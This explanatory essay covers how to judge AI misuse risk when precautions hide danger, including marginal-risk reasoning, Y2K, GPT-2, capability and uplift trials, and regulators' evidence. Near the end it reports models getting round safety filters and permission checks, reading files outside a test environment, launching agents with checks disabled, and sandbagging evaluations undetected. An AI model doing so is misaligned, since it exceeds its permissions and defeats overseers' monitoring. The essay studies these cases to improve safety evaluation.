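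The reader used these figures to show that an extra developer can add much less than its share of the total risk. But using this method to judge every developer leaves most of the risk unassigned. If each of the three compares itself with a world that already contains the other two, each concludes that it adds 2.88 points. Those contributions add up to 8.64 points of an 89.28% chance of disaster, so no developer is held responsible for the remaining 80.64 points.

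This matters most when developers release similar models at about the same time. Each can treat the other's model as part of the existing world and judge its own release harmless. Averaging the risk each developer adds over the possible release orders would avoid this problem. In the simpler example, each developer adds 8 in one order and nothing in the other, so each would be responsible for 4.

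Tse and colleagues, who wrote their framework for Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI, also make precautions depend on how a model compares with others. They recommend the most intensive testing for open-weight models that exceed the best closed ones, standard testing for models that match them, and lighter measures for models well below them. A developer could therefore finish a model that needs the most intensive testing, wait while its competitors improve, and then release the same model under lighter rules.

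Tse and colleagues also consider how well society can withstand the harm. This consideration would justify the lighter rules if defenders had used the delay to repair their software.

### Where the argument for marginal risk holds

Absolute risk can be roughly estimated for cybercrime, though defenders of marginal risk reply that it is too hard to measure. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime does about $500 billion of damage a year worldwide, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They treat this as the level without AI, though the estimate dates from early 2026 and may already include some AI-assisted crime.

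They then calculate the expected harm from each type of attack by multiplying the number of attempts in a year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. The harm AI adds is the difference between the results with and without it. For example, 1,000 attempts with a 10% success rate and $1 million of damage per success would cost $100 million. If AI doubled the attempts and raised the success rate to 15%, the cost would be $300 million, so AI would have added $200 million.

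The calculation also includes a multiplier for how the developer releases the model. It is 1 for a model that the public can use through the developer's own service, lower for one restricted to trusted users, and possibly higher for an open-weight model. This multiplier has the weakest evidence of any part of the calculation, and Anterola and colleagues describe their values as illustrative. A company would need it to know how much harm its safeguards prevent, so the difficulty of measuring risk also affects the argument for matching.

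The reply is stronger for other dangers. Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to set a numerical threshold for biological risk. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray and colleagues (2025) usually estimate the risk without language models first and then add the models' effect, but they note that loss of control has no such baseline. An AI system can't escape human control in a world without AI, so the whole risk is new and there are no past cases to estimate it from.

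In these areas, comparing two models may be easier than estimating the chance of a catastrophe. If both get the same scores on a good set of biology tests, a developer learns that they have similar abilities, which is useful even without an estimate of the danger. But the developer still doesn't know who can get access to the models or whether they are more dangerous together.

Another reply is that using a pre-AI baseline can lead to useless safeguards. If a free and widely known model already gives attackers everything they need, a filter on a similar model won't stop them, even though both models look dangerous compared with 2023. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a fixed baseline could handicap careful developers, and that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. This is a good reason not to choose every safeguard by a pre-AI baseline, but developers can still use one to report how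 much danger AI has added. Also, a filter that no longer stops attackers may still prevent accidents.

Nobody can recall an open-weight model, which is the strongest reason to treat a rival's release as permanent. But the developer of a closed model can add safeguards later, and a company that had matched its earlier, weaker precautions would then be the less careful of the two.

Even for open-weight models, the reply applies only to capabilities those models have. In July 2026 the best of them were months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks, so they gave the leading developers little excuse to leave their newest models unguarded. Because releasing weights is permanent, developers also have reason to take more care beforehand. Tse and colleagues report that Z.ai, citing the risk of misuse, first let vetted security partners test its GLM-5.3 model in controlled settings, then widened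 access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

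## How can a successful precaution make the risk look absent?

When precautions succeed, few or no incidents happen, and people can mistake this for proof that there was no danger. The lack of incidents is still evidence against danger, but it is much weaker when people were careful than when they weren't.

### The preparedness paradox and the prevention paradox

The phrase "preparedness paradox" now usually means that good preparation leads people to dismiss the danger. Levees, for example, keep a floodplain dry for so long that people come to think of it as safe and build houses there. General Omar Bradley used the phrase differently in 1949, when he told Congress that military planners had to spend a great deal to have an army ready, but that the country could bankrupt itself by spending too much.

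People often confuse the way a successful precaution hides a risk with the "prevention paradox", which the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described in 1981 and which concerns who benefits from a public-health measure. As *Prevention, precision prevention and precision medicine* explains, a large number of people at small risk can produce more cases of a disease than a small number at high risk. Suppose 1,000 people have a 10% chance of a heart attack and 99,000 have a 1% chance. The first group will have about 100 heart attacks and the second about 990. A change of diet that halves everyone's risk would prevent about 545 heart attacks, but each person in the larger group would have only a 1 in 200 chance of benefiting.

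Rose's paradox can arise even when everyone knows the exact risks, because the diet would still do nothing for most of the people who followed it. The preparedness paradox, by contrast, is a mistake about evidence that people make after a precaution has worked. Some scientists used Rose's term for this mistake during the COVID-19 pandemic, so "prevention paradox" now has two meanings.

### The year 2000 problem

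Many older computer programs stored years as two digits and would read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent several years finding and repairing them. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) puts the worldwide cost at $300 billion to $500 billion, but warns that the evidence is poor. When 2000 arrived, little went visibly wrong, and according to Slate, people concluded that the whole thing had been a ruse.

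In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005) argued that most of the money spent preparing for Y2K was wasted. His main evidence is that those who did little had no serious trouble. Italy's official Y2K body didn't meet until February 1999, and the country repaired only critical systems. Many small businesses elsewhere were also unprepared.

Quiggin also thought the evidence was clear before 2000 began. Many organisations started their 2000 financial year during 1999, which should have exposed faulty software early. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would happen in 1999, which implies about twice as many in 2000. Since nobody had reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, Quiggin's best estimate of critical failures in 2000 was also zero. He would have repaired critical systems in advance and fixed most others only if they failed.

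Thomas, who ran the consultancy Deloitte's international services for the year 2000 problem, describes what happened when engineers tested their systems by moving the clocks forward. In 1998 a Swedish nuclear utility set its reactor's computers to 1 January 2000, and they shut the reactor down. When the carmaker Chrysler ran a similar test at an assembly plant, the security system stopped anyone from entering or leaving. These tests are better evidence of the risk than the quiet new year, because they show what some unrepaired systems would have done.

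Some faults did get through. Nine British hospitals used a program that began miscalculating women's dates of birth in January 2000. More than 150 pregnant women received wrong test results, and the hospitals told women at high risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome that they needed no further tests.

Italy is also a less clear comparison than it seems. According to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), countries that started late could use tools and lessons from those that had started early. Official reports also missed many problems. On an international website, 32 countries reported no incidents, although reliable news services had found many in those countries. Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* reports that the committee's chairman, Senator Bob Bennett, said people abroad had been too embarrassed to talk about their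 problems.

Thomas quotes figures showing that Italy did spend money on the problem, about $97 per telephone line in 1999, compared with $195 in the United States. Italy's experience suggests that a country starting late could manage with about half the American effort, but it doesn't show that no effort was needed.

Quiggin replies that if borrowing other countries' work was effective, Australia should have done it too. That might have suited Australia, but somebody had to develop the tools first. When the first developer of a dangerous AI model pays for tests and safeguards that others can copy, it is in a similar position to whoever developed those tools.

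The Senate committee judged the effort justified, but called the low level of disruption abroad "somewhat surprising". It also found that experts had greatly overestimated how many embedded chips, the small processors inside equipment such as lifts, would fail. In late 1998 and early 1999, they expected 2% to 3% to fail, but tests late in 1999 suggested a failure rate of 0.001%. Thomas agrees that some suppliers and consultants exaggerated the threat to win business.

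None of these sources was neutral. Quiggin had publicly doubted the threat in 1999, Thomas had sold repair services, and the committee had spent two years urging people to prepare. But their evidence is fairly consistent. Some critical systems needed repair, and organisations probably spent a lot of money on others that could have waited.

### Germany's first COVID-19 wave

In an April 2020 interview, which CodeBlue republished, the German virologist Christian Drosten said that people could see the hospitals weren't overwhelmed and didn't understand why their shops had to close. He said they were looking at Germany and not at New York or Spain. He called this the prevention paradox and said he was receiving death threats.

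*Mechanics of pandemics* (Contreras, Dönges and colleagues, 2026) explains how controlling a dangerous disease can hide the danger. If a disease sends many of its victims to intensive care, hospitals fill up while only a small share of the population is infected. A government that wants to protect the hospitals has to keep infections rare, so most people won't know anyone who is ill. For example, if 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, someone with 150 acquaintances has only about a 1.5% chance of knowing a current patient. Colds are much less dangerous, but almost everybody knows someone with one because nobody tries to stop them from spreading.

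There is good evidence that Germany faced a real danger. Cases were growing exponentially in March, and nearby countries such as Italy were already suffering badly. Germany locked down from 22 March to 3 May, after which cases fell steadily and stayed low over the summer.

The lockdown was only one reason for the relatively low death rate among known cases. *COVID-19 in Germany and China* also credits early and widespread testing, a good healthcare system, and the young age of the first people infected, many of whom caught the virus at carnival meetings and ski resorts. Contreras and colleagues add that people took voluntary precautions during the first wave, and that official measures often overlap. Closing schools already keeps many parents at home, so an order to work from home achieves less.

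A German shopkeeper could therefore have been right that closing a particular shop did little, but wrong to think the virus was harmless. The quiet hospitals weren't good evidence for either belief.

### How much a quiet year should change a belief

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a danger is real. If it is real, it causes visible harm in 20% of years without precautions and in 1% of years with them. If it isn't real, no harm occurs.

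In a hypothetical set of 1,000 such cases, 500 involve a real danger. Without precautions, 100 of those 500 cause visible harm in the first year. The other 400 cause none, and neither do the 500 harmless cases, so the danger is real in 400 of the 900 cases without visible harm, or 44.4%. With precautions, only 5 of the dangerous cases cause visible harm, so the danger is real in 495 of the 995 cases without it, or 49.7%.

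| Quiet years in a row | Belief that the danger is real, without precautions | Belief that the danger is real, with precautions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 44.4% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 24.7% | 48.7% |
| 10 | 9.7% | 47.5% |

An incident-free year without precautions is evidence of safety, and ten in a row are strong evidence. With precautions, about 22 incident-free years lower the belief that the risk exists as much as one incident-free year without them.

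Suppose the first developer has guarded its model well for five years without visible harm, and a later developer treats those years as if the model had been unguarded. The later developer puts the chance that the danger is real at 24.7%, when it should still be 48.7%. If it releases a similar model without safeguards, it will expect a 4.9% chance of visible harm in the first year, about half the correct figure of 9.7%. After only one year the mistake would be small, with an estimate of 44.4% instead of 49.7%, but it grows as the record without visible harm gets longer.

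Treating zero recorded harms as zero risk is a related mistake, and medical researchers have a rule for avoiding it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* describes the "rule of three", which applies to groups of more than 30 people. If none of *n* patients suffers a particular side effect, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is 3/*n*. With 300 patients, the risk could still be as high as 1%. If each month of an AI model's use counts as a separate trial, the monthly risk could still be as high as about 8% after 36 months without a recorded harm. That limit applies only while the safeguards stay in place, just as a low-dose trial is a poor guide to the side effects of a high dose.

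People usually don't know how well the precautions work, although the example has so far assumed that they do. Suppose the precautions are equally likely to cut the annual risk of harm from 20% to 1% or to leave it at 20%.

| Possibility | Before the quiet year | After it |
|---|---|---|
| No danger | 50% | 52.8% |
| Real danger, effective safeguards | 25% | 26.1% |
| Real danger, useless safeguards | 25% | 21.1% |

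After a year without an incident, the probability that the danger is real falls from 50% to 47.2%, more than it would if the safeguards were certain to work. But the probability that the danger is real and the safeguards are effective rises slightly. A sceptic and a cautious developer can therefore both become a little more confident in their views after the same year, without either of them miscalculating.

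### Can this reasoning excuse any false alarm?

Quiggin noticed that officials who recommended repairing every computer took little personal risk, because they could credit the repairs if nothing went wrong. Officials who recommended waiting would have taken the blame for any failure. Quiet Babylon's *Averting Disaster* compares the problem to tiger repellent, which seems to work perfectly wherever there are no tigers.

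This objection is serious because if a company says that harm would prove its warning right, and that the absence of harm proves its safeguards worked, nothing that happens can count against it. But the calculation doesn't support the company's reasoning, since a year without harm never makes the danger more likely to be real, even with precautions. Someone who started the year thinking there was a 5% chance that the danger was real would end it at 4.95%, and would still need some other reason to take the warning seriously. The clock tests gave people such a reason in the case of the year 2000 problem, because engineers could see the failures for themselves.

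The company also needs evidence that its precautions were strong enough to explain the absence of harm. The 2009 swine flu pandemic shows how precautions can fail to explain a mild outcome. Slate asked at the time whether a season with few deaths would mean that the danger had been exaggerated or that vaccination had worked. In Europe, vaccination is a weak explanation, because fewer people than expected took the vaccine, even though it was available before or at the start of the wave that caused most of the deaths (Reintjes, Das and colleagues, 2016, *Pandemic Public Health Paradox*). According to *The Legacy of the Pandemic Preparedness Regime*, officials set aside plans written for a severe pandemic because the threat turned out milder than they had anticipated.

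The planners had overestimated that pandemic, but they weren't foolish to prepare, because they had to decide before they knew how severe it would be. Their case shows that people can sometimes recognise a false alarm even after taking precautions, by checking whether the precautions could explain why the outcome was milder than expected.

Often nobody checks afterwards whether a precaution was needed. Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion on the year 2000 problem, but Quiggin found that the official account of the programme was a 17-page report that didn't compare costs and benefits. He recommended evaluating such programmes afterwards and officially assigning someone to argue against the consensus. A careful developer should welcome both, since otherwise outsiders can't tell its warnings from a false alarm.

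### GPT-2's staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write plausible paragraphs of text, but withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to produce disinformation and spam on a large scale. It published a small version at once, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. Two researchers published their own copy of the full-sized model in August. By November OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and the large-scale disinformation and spam it had feared from GPT-2 never became apparent.

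Critics of Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview cited GPT-2 as a precedent. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* points out that the world greeted GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, with enthusiasm and adjusted to the faults of later models. It says that Anthropic's caution may be justified, but that the way both Anthropic and OpenAI presented their models had elements of a publicity stunt.

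The lack of visible harm before the full release is weak evidence that GPT-2 was safe, because most people couldn't use the full model. The period afterwards is much more informative, because anyone could download the model and OpenAI could no longer control how they used it. If the delay had been preventing serious harm, that harm should have become visible after the release, unless people had used the delay to build good defences. No serious harm became visible, so GPT-2 itself was probably not very dangerous.

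Some harm from GPT-2 could have gone unnoticed, because readers may not recognise machine-written spam or propaganda. People who wanted to produce it also soon had better models, so the lack of visible harm in later years is less informative about GPT-2.

GPT-2's record doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong to wait. The company didn't know in February what everyone knew by the end of the year, and waiting nine months to learn more was a fairly small sacrifice. The record also doesn't show that the delay prevented any harm.

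The GPT-2 case is an even weaker guide to Mythos Preview. OpenAI's fears about GPT-2 depended mostly on a forecast of how people would use convincing text, whereas Anthropic could point to specific flaws that Mythos Preview had found and maintainers had then repaired. A previous false alarm is a reason to ask for such evidence, but it doesn't refute the evidence a company provides.

### Software flaws and attacks in 2026

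By mid-November 2026, security researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws that year, over twice the total for 2025. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%.

The percentage held steady, but the number of exploited flaws more than doubled. At 1.4%, attackers would have exploited about 1,400 of the flaws recorded in 2026, compared with fewer than 700 of those recorded in 2025. If AI had mostly added trivial flaws that no attacker wanted to use, the percentage should have fallen. But these figures don't measure damage, because attackers can use one flaw against thousands of victims or several flaws against the same one. Attackers may also not have exploited the newest flaws yet.

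Repairs were slow for at least one important group of flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes VulnCheck's critical review of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, so only about 4% were marked as fixed. Maintainers may have repaired some others without anyone updating the ledger, and they may have started with the most dangerous.

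No visible cyber catastrophe followed the release of models with these abilities. There are at least five possible explanations, and they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| The danger was overstated | Serious attacks don't increase much, even after attackers have had time to use a similar model without safeguards |
| Safeguards stopped attackers | Developers' records show serious attempts that the safeguards blocked, and attacks increase when a similar unguarded model becomes available |
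| Defenders repaired the important flaws in time | Attackers succeed much less often against repaired systems than against unrepaired ones |
| Attackers were slow to change their methods | Attacks increase later, even if models and safeguards stay the same |
| Victims didn't notice the attacks | Investigators later discover serious break-ins that date from 2026 |

The ledger is some evidence that repairs don't explain most of the calm, but it isn't conclusive, because a few hundred well-chosen repairs could matter more than thousands of others. The number of exploited flaws rose, which is a reason to doubt that nothing changed, but attackers may have exploited many of them without AI. The other explanations remain possible, and several could be true at once.

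The year 2026 is also hard to classify as one with or without precautions. The public could use some capable models only with filters, GPT-5.5 had fewer limits on who could use it, and open-weight models had few effective safeguards but were months behind. The lack of a catastrophe is therefore stronger evidence of safety than it would have been if every model had been fully guarded, but weaker than if none had been. Direct tests of the models and their safeguards could narrow down the explanations much faster than waiting another year.

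### When a catastrophe would leave no witnesses

A period without disasters can also mislead people who took no precautions. *The Anti-Preparedness Paradox* (2025) compares two civilisations that face the same risk from asteroids. One watches for asteroids and deflects them. The other does nothing, and as long as no asteroid hits, its people think their policy is working. If an asteroid does hit, it destroys the civilisation, and nobody survives to admit the mistake.

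Suppose 1,000 civilisations ignore asteroids, and each has a 1% chance every year of an impact that wipes it out. After a century, about 366 are left. Each has a 100-year record without a disaster, but any survivors would have the same record if the annual risk were 10%. A civilisation that deflects asteroids has better information about the risk, because it can count the ones it deflected.

This selection effect complicates the earlier calculation, in which people could observe either a quiet year or a harmful one. When the harm would kill everyone, only a quiet year leaves anyone to observe it, so survivors can't find such a catastrophe in their own civilisation's history, however likely it was. Philosophers disagree about whether survivors should still treat their survival as evidence that the danger was small.

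The effect matters for the most extreme possibility, in which humanity permanently loses control of AI systems and doesn't survive. A government that waited for a clear example of this before requiring precautions could never act on it. The effect doesn't apply to most of the harms that AI models could cause, such as an attack on a hospital's network, because plenty of people would be left to investigate.

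## How can a regulator tell a contained risk from one that was never there?

A regulator can learn a lot from testing the model with its safeguards switched off, but little from the absence of harm. If skilled testers try hard and the unguarded model can't help with an attack, there was probably little danger to contain. If the unguarded model can help and the guarded one can't, the safeguards are containing a risk. Human trials, records of attempted misuse and reports of near misses also provide evidence, even when precautions succeed.

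### The same model with and without safeguards

A pre-mitigation evaluation tests a model without its safeguards, and a post-mitigation evaluation tests it with them. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should run both, share the results with approved government bodies, and publish at least whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. It also proposes giving government agencies access to models without safeguards, so that officials can check the companies' claims.

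The unguarded test estimates the worst that could happen if attackers stole the weights, trained the refusals away or found a jailbreak. The guarded test estimates what people could do through the developer's own service. Together, the two tests have four possible results.

| | Model refuses dangerous requests | Model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| Low capability | Little danger now, and safeguards that may work on a stronger model | Little danger now, but the developer should fix the safeguards before it builds a stronger model |
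| High capability | Possibly safe to offer through the developer's service, but not to publish as an open-weight model | Not safe to release in any form without stronger safeguards |

A highly capable model that reliably refuses harmful requests poses a contained risk, while a model with low capability is closer to posing no risk. Either could go a year without incidents, and a regulator can tell them apart only by having them tested without their safeguards.

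Bowen and colleagues assessed capability and compliance separately in four models. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated capability with about 400 multiple-choice questions on weapons-related chemistry, which were mild enough that the models almost never refused. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as requests an attacker might make, kept the 39 that a filter classed as unsafe, and measured how often each model complied. Their summary, *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), uses thresholds of 60% accuracy and 20% compliance, which they call arbitrary.

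| Model | Accuracy | Compliance | Result under these thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% | High capability, weak refusal |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% | High capability, strong refusal |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% | Low capability, strong refusal |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% | Low capability, strong refusal |

A regulator who tested only refusals would have seen no difference between o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, although o1 scored much higher on knowledge, and a regulator who tested only knowledge would have missed the difference in refusals between o1 and GPT-4o. The verdicts also depend heavily on the thresholds. With an accuracy threshold of 80%, all four models count as low in capability, and GPT-4o's weak refusals become a warning about future models. With only 39 requests, changing one answer moves the compliance rate by about 2.6 percentage points.

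Bowen and colleagues argue that refusal tests are useful even when a developer has proved that its model lacks a dangerous ability, because they also show whether the safeguards will be ready for the next model. Others think the proof that the ability is missing is enough. A more practical objection is that developers may have to build an unguarded version of the model for testing, which thieves could steal. Bowen and colleagues would address this with tight security and restricted access.

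In 2025 they found that OpenAI had reported tests of o1 both on versions that rarely refused and on versions with safeguards. Anthropic had reported only the first kind of test, and Google only the second. Meta had published one vague sentence about weapons risks from Llama 3.1, and DeepSeek had published no safety tests for its V3 model.

Some companies have since improved. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, identifies the version used in each test. With its safeguards off, the model wrote working attacks on part of the Firefox browser in 245 of 250 attempts. On most interfaces, cyber requests caught by Fable 5.1's filters go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Based on how consistently the filters had triggered, Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 gives attackers no more help than Opus 4.8 does.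 It didn't publish separate cyber capability scores for Fable 5.1. The UK institute's network tests with safeguards off provide similar evidence from outside the companies.

Open-weight developers can also report both results. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives biology test scores for Beam, the company's first open-weight model, and reports that it refused 64.6% of high-risk biology requests. The capability scores matter more for Beam because anyone can train an open-weight model to stop refusing. Disclosure elsewhere is still poor, as the four F grades for risk assessment in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index suggest.

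### Trials with people

A model can answer hard questions about a virus and still be little help to someone in a laboratory. Researchers can measure the practical help by comparing a group given access to the model with a group that has only the internet.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial of this kind. The researchers randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters off. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, with no instructions beyond the goal of each task.

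Of the 77 people with models, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). The group with models did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%), but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. They also got further through almost all the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues later pooled the results and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So the trial makes a very large effect unlikely, but not a moderate one.

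The safety filters were off, so they can't explain the low success rate. That makes the trial much better evidence about the underlying danger than several years without an attack by users of guarded models. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 30 skilled forecasters and 47 experts in biosecurity or virology to predict the trial's results. METR (2026), some of whose staff worked on the trial, says the outcome surprised most of the experts and forecasters and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat.

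A desk-based study had a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems and up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and on three of four tests they beat experts who had no models. Answering questions is a different task from growing cells, so the 4.16 and the 1.4 measure different things. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against comparing such figures directly and recommends reporting results separately for different kinds of user. For example, a state laboratory may gain proportionally less from a model than a novice does, but use even a small gain to do more harm.

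Companies' own trials have been much smaller. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only Anthropic, out of seven developers, with running a human uplift trial. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, with or without an unguarded Claude model. According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), the measured advantage was 2.53-fold for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70-fold for Claude Sonnet 4. Zhang and colleagues say that this kind of result contributed to Anthropic's decision to give Opus 4 stricter protections.

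Reflection AI ran a trial before it released Beam in November 2026. Twenty people without science degrees had five hours to plan how to reconstruct the 1918 influenza virus in a laboratory. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but one Kimi user, who scored 56, accounted for about 85% of that group's points.

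Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The trial can't establish this, because every participant had a model, leaving no internet-only group for comparison. It is also too small to rule out occasional success. Even if all ten people in a group fail, the true success rate could be as high as 26%. An attack needs only one capable person, so the single high score may matter more than the averages.

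### Blocked requests and banned accounts

If nobody tried to misuse a model, its safeguards had nothing to prevent. Developers' records of blocked requests and banned accounts can show whether people have tried, but the raw totals are easy to misread.

Suppose users have 10 million conversations with a model in a month, and 100 of them are serious attempts at misuse. The developer's filter catches 95 of these, but it also wrongly blocks 1 in 1,000 harmless conversations, or about 10,000. The developer could report more than 10,000 blocked conversations, though fewer than 1% of them were serious attempts at misuse. If it then halved the false alarms, the total would fall to about 5,100 even though attackers had not changed their behavior.

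When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said it had deliberately made the filters stricter than would be ideal. The Fable 5.1 filters produce fewer false alarms, which could by itself lower Anthropic's total. A fall in that total would therefore be poor evidence that attackers had lost interest.

A regulator would learn more from a random sample of blocked conversations that investigators had read closely than from a count of banned accounts. The investigators could estimate how many people were involved, how skilled they were and whether they came back under another name. A count of banned accounts can overstate the number of attackers, because one person can open a dozen accounts, and it also leaves out attackers who got past the filters.

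Records from several companies would be better still. In the Mexican government hack, the attacker moved from Claude to ChatGPT, so neither company could see the whole attack. A confirmed attempt shows that someone wanted to cause harm, but the regulator still needs results from testing the model without safeguards to judge whether it would have helped them.

### Near misses

A near miss, in which something goes wrong but causes little or no harm, can expose a weakness that years without a disaster would not. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low" after Claude models broke into real companies' systems during tests. It thought its arguments probably still supported the "very low" rating, but the incidents had made it less certain.

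In September Anthropic reported that an outside tester had seen Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low severity. While monitoring its own staff's use of the model, Anthropic had also caught it getting round safety filters or broken permission checks, and occasionally launching other agents with those checks disabled. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the model responses it monitored, which could still mean nearly 1,000 cases in 10 million responses.

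A company that monitors its models closely will find more near misses than one that barely looks, so an empty list can be a sign of neglect. Before comparing totals, a regulator should ask how much activity each company monitored and how good its monitors are. If the regulator punishes companies for what they report, it will probably receive fewer reports, even where the law requires them.

### Comparing groups with different access

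Developers often release a strong model to some people before others. For example, OpenAI planned to give trusted users access to GPT-6 Astra's more advanced cyber abilities, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

A regulator wouldn't learn much from comparing trusted users with the public, because the groups were different to begin with. If the trusted users caused no harm, that could be because the model was safe or because the developer chose honest people. A fairer comparison would be to take 200 organisations that had already passed the checks, give a random half of them access at once, and give the rest access three months later. Differences between the two halves in flaws repaired or accidents would then probably come from the model.

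This still wouldn't show what criminals would do, since neither half should include them. The developer can learn that only by widening access further, while monitoring use and being ready to restore the old restrictions.

### When a rival releases a similar model without safeguards

A developer that releases a dangerous model without safeguards is in effect running an experiment on the public. Nobody designed the experiment or agreed to take part, and nobody can stop it if the model is open-weight. Since it has already happened, a regulator should try to learn from it.

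Something like this experiment has already begun in biology. Reflection AI asked 13 open-weight models questions about laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens. The models answered 48.3% to 61% correctly, compared with a reference score of 31% for human experts. In another test, ten of the 13 refused fewer than 36% of the high-risk requests, and a skilled user could remove the refusals from any of them. If such knowledge were all an attacker needed, attempts should become more common.

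Several things could make the result hard to interpret. The unguarded model may be weaker than the guarded one it resembles, as GPT-5.5 probably was compared with Mythos Preview. Attackers may be slow to use the unguarded model, and defenders may already have repaired their systems, so a harmless release in November wouldn't mean the same release would have been harmless in April. When developers release several models at about the same time, investigators may not be able to tell which one an attacker used.

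For rare disasters, the experiment may take too long to be useful. If an unguarded model led to one biological attack every 20 years on average, there would be a 95% chance of no attack in the first year. The experiment works much better for common crimes such as fraud or break-ins, where a real change could show up within months. Even then, a regulator needs crime figures from before the release and investigators who record which AI tools the criminals used.

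### Why the tests can mislead

Testers may not try hard enough. In one of Anthropic's exploit-writing tests, the model sometimes stopped before using all its permitted turns. When the testers' software prompted it to continue, its average score rose from 11.80 to 12.61 out of 16. On a task that involved getting DNA sequences past safety screening, Beam averaged 27.9% across all attempts, but 51.6% when only the best of three attempts at each sequence was counted. An attacker who can recognise a good attempt can discard the others. A regulator should therefore ask how many attempts the testers made, and whether scores were still rising when they stopped.

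A model may also underperform because it recognises that it is being tested. Anterola and colleagues suggest that this could explain a dip in Claude Opus 4.6's measured help with biology. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, when pushed to evade the monitors, could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected. The experiment doesn't show that the model does this unprompted. Anthropic found no deliberate underperformance when it monitored Mythos 5.1. But if a model can hide underperformance from its monitors, a lack of detected cases is weak evidence, for the same reason that a year without attacks is.

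Tests can leave out obstacles that real attackers would face. The Firefox test omitted the browser's process sandbox, which an attacker would also have to defeat. Anthropic plans to stop using a DNA-screening test developed by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio because it doubts that a good score means the designs would work biologically. Laboratory trials include more of the real obstacles, but they can understate the danger if participants use the models badly. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 40% of participants with models never uploaded a photograph of their work to ask what had gone wrong. In the desk study, models working alone often did better than novices using them.

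Expert opinion is less reliable than a controlled comparison. Anthropic asked three chemistry experts to rate how much Mythos 5.1 had helped them, from 0 to 4. Two thought it comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist. The third gave it 0, meaning it offered nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search.

Most developers assess the risks of their own models. Anthropic ran most of the tests of Mythos 5.1 itself. METR had access to the model for ten business days but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, and said it wasn't trying to verify compliance with any particular threshold. Reflection AI rated Beam's risk as "Limited", a category it defines by comparison with similar open-weight models. Beam could therefore receive that rating even if all of those models were dangerous.

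### A rule for relaxing precautions

A developer should relax a precaution only if it has evidence other than the lack of harm. In practice, it would have to do four things:

1. Test the unguarded model, and show either that it lacks the dangerous ability or that something other than the precaution would prevent the harm.
2. Say in advance which results would justify relaxing the precaution and which would make the developer restore it.
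3. Relax the precaution in steps, and keep it ready to switch back on.
4. Give outsiders enough access to check the evidence, including access to the unguarded model.

The rule needn't apply when a developer is only reducing false alarms. If a filter blocks a student's question about ordinary cell biology, the developer can correct the error after checking that the filter still blocks the requests it is meant to block. The developer would need to go through the full process to allow something it had blocked on purpose.

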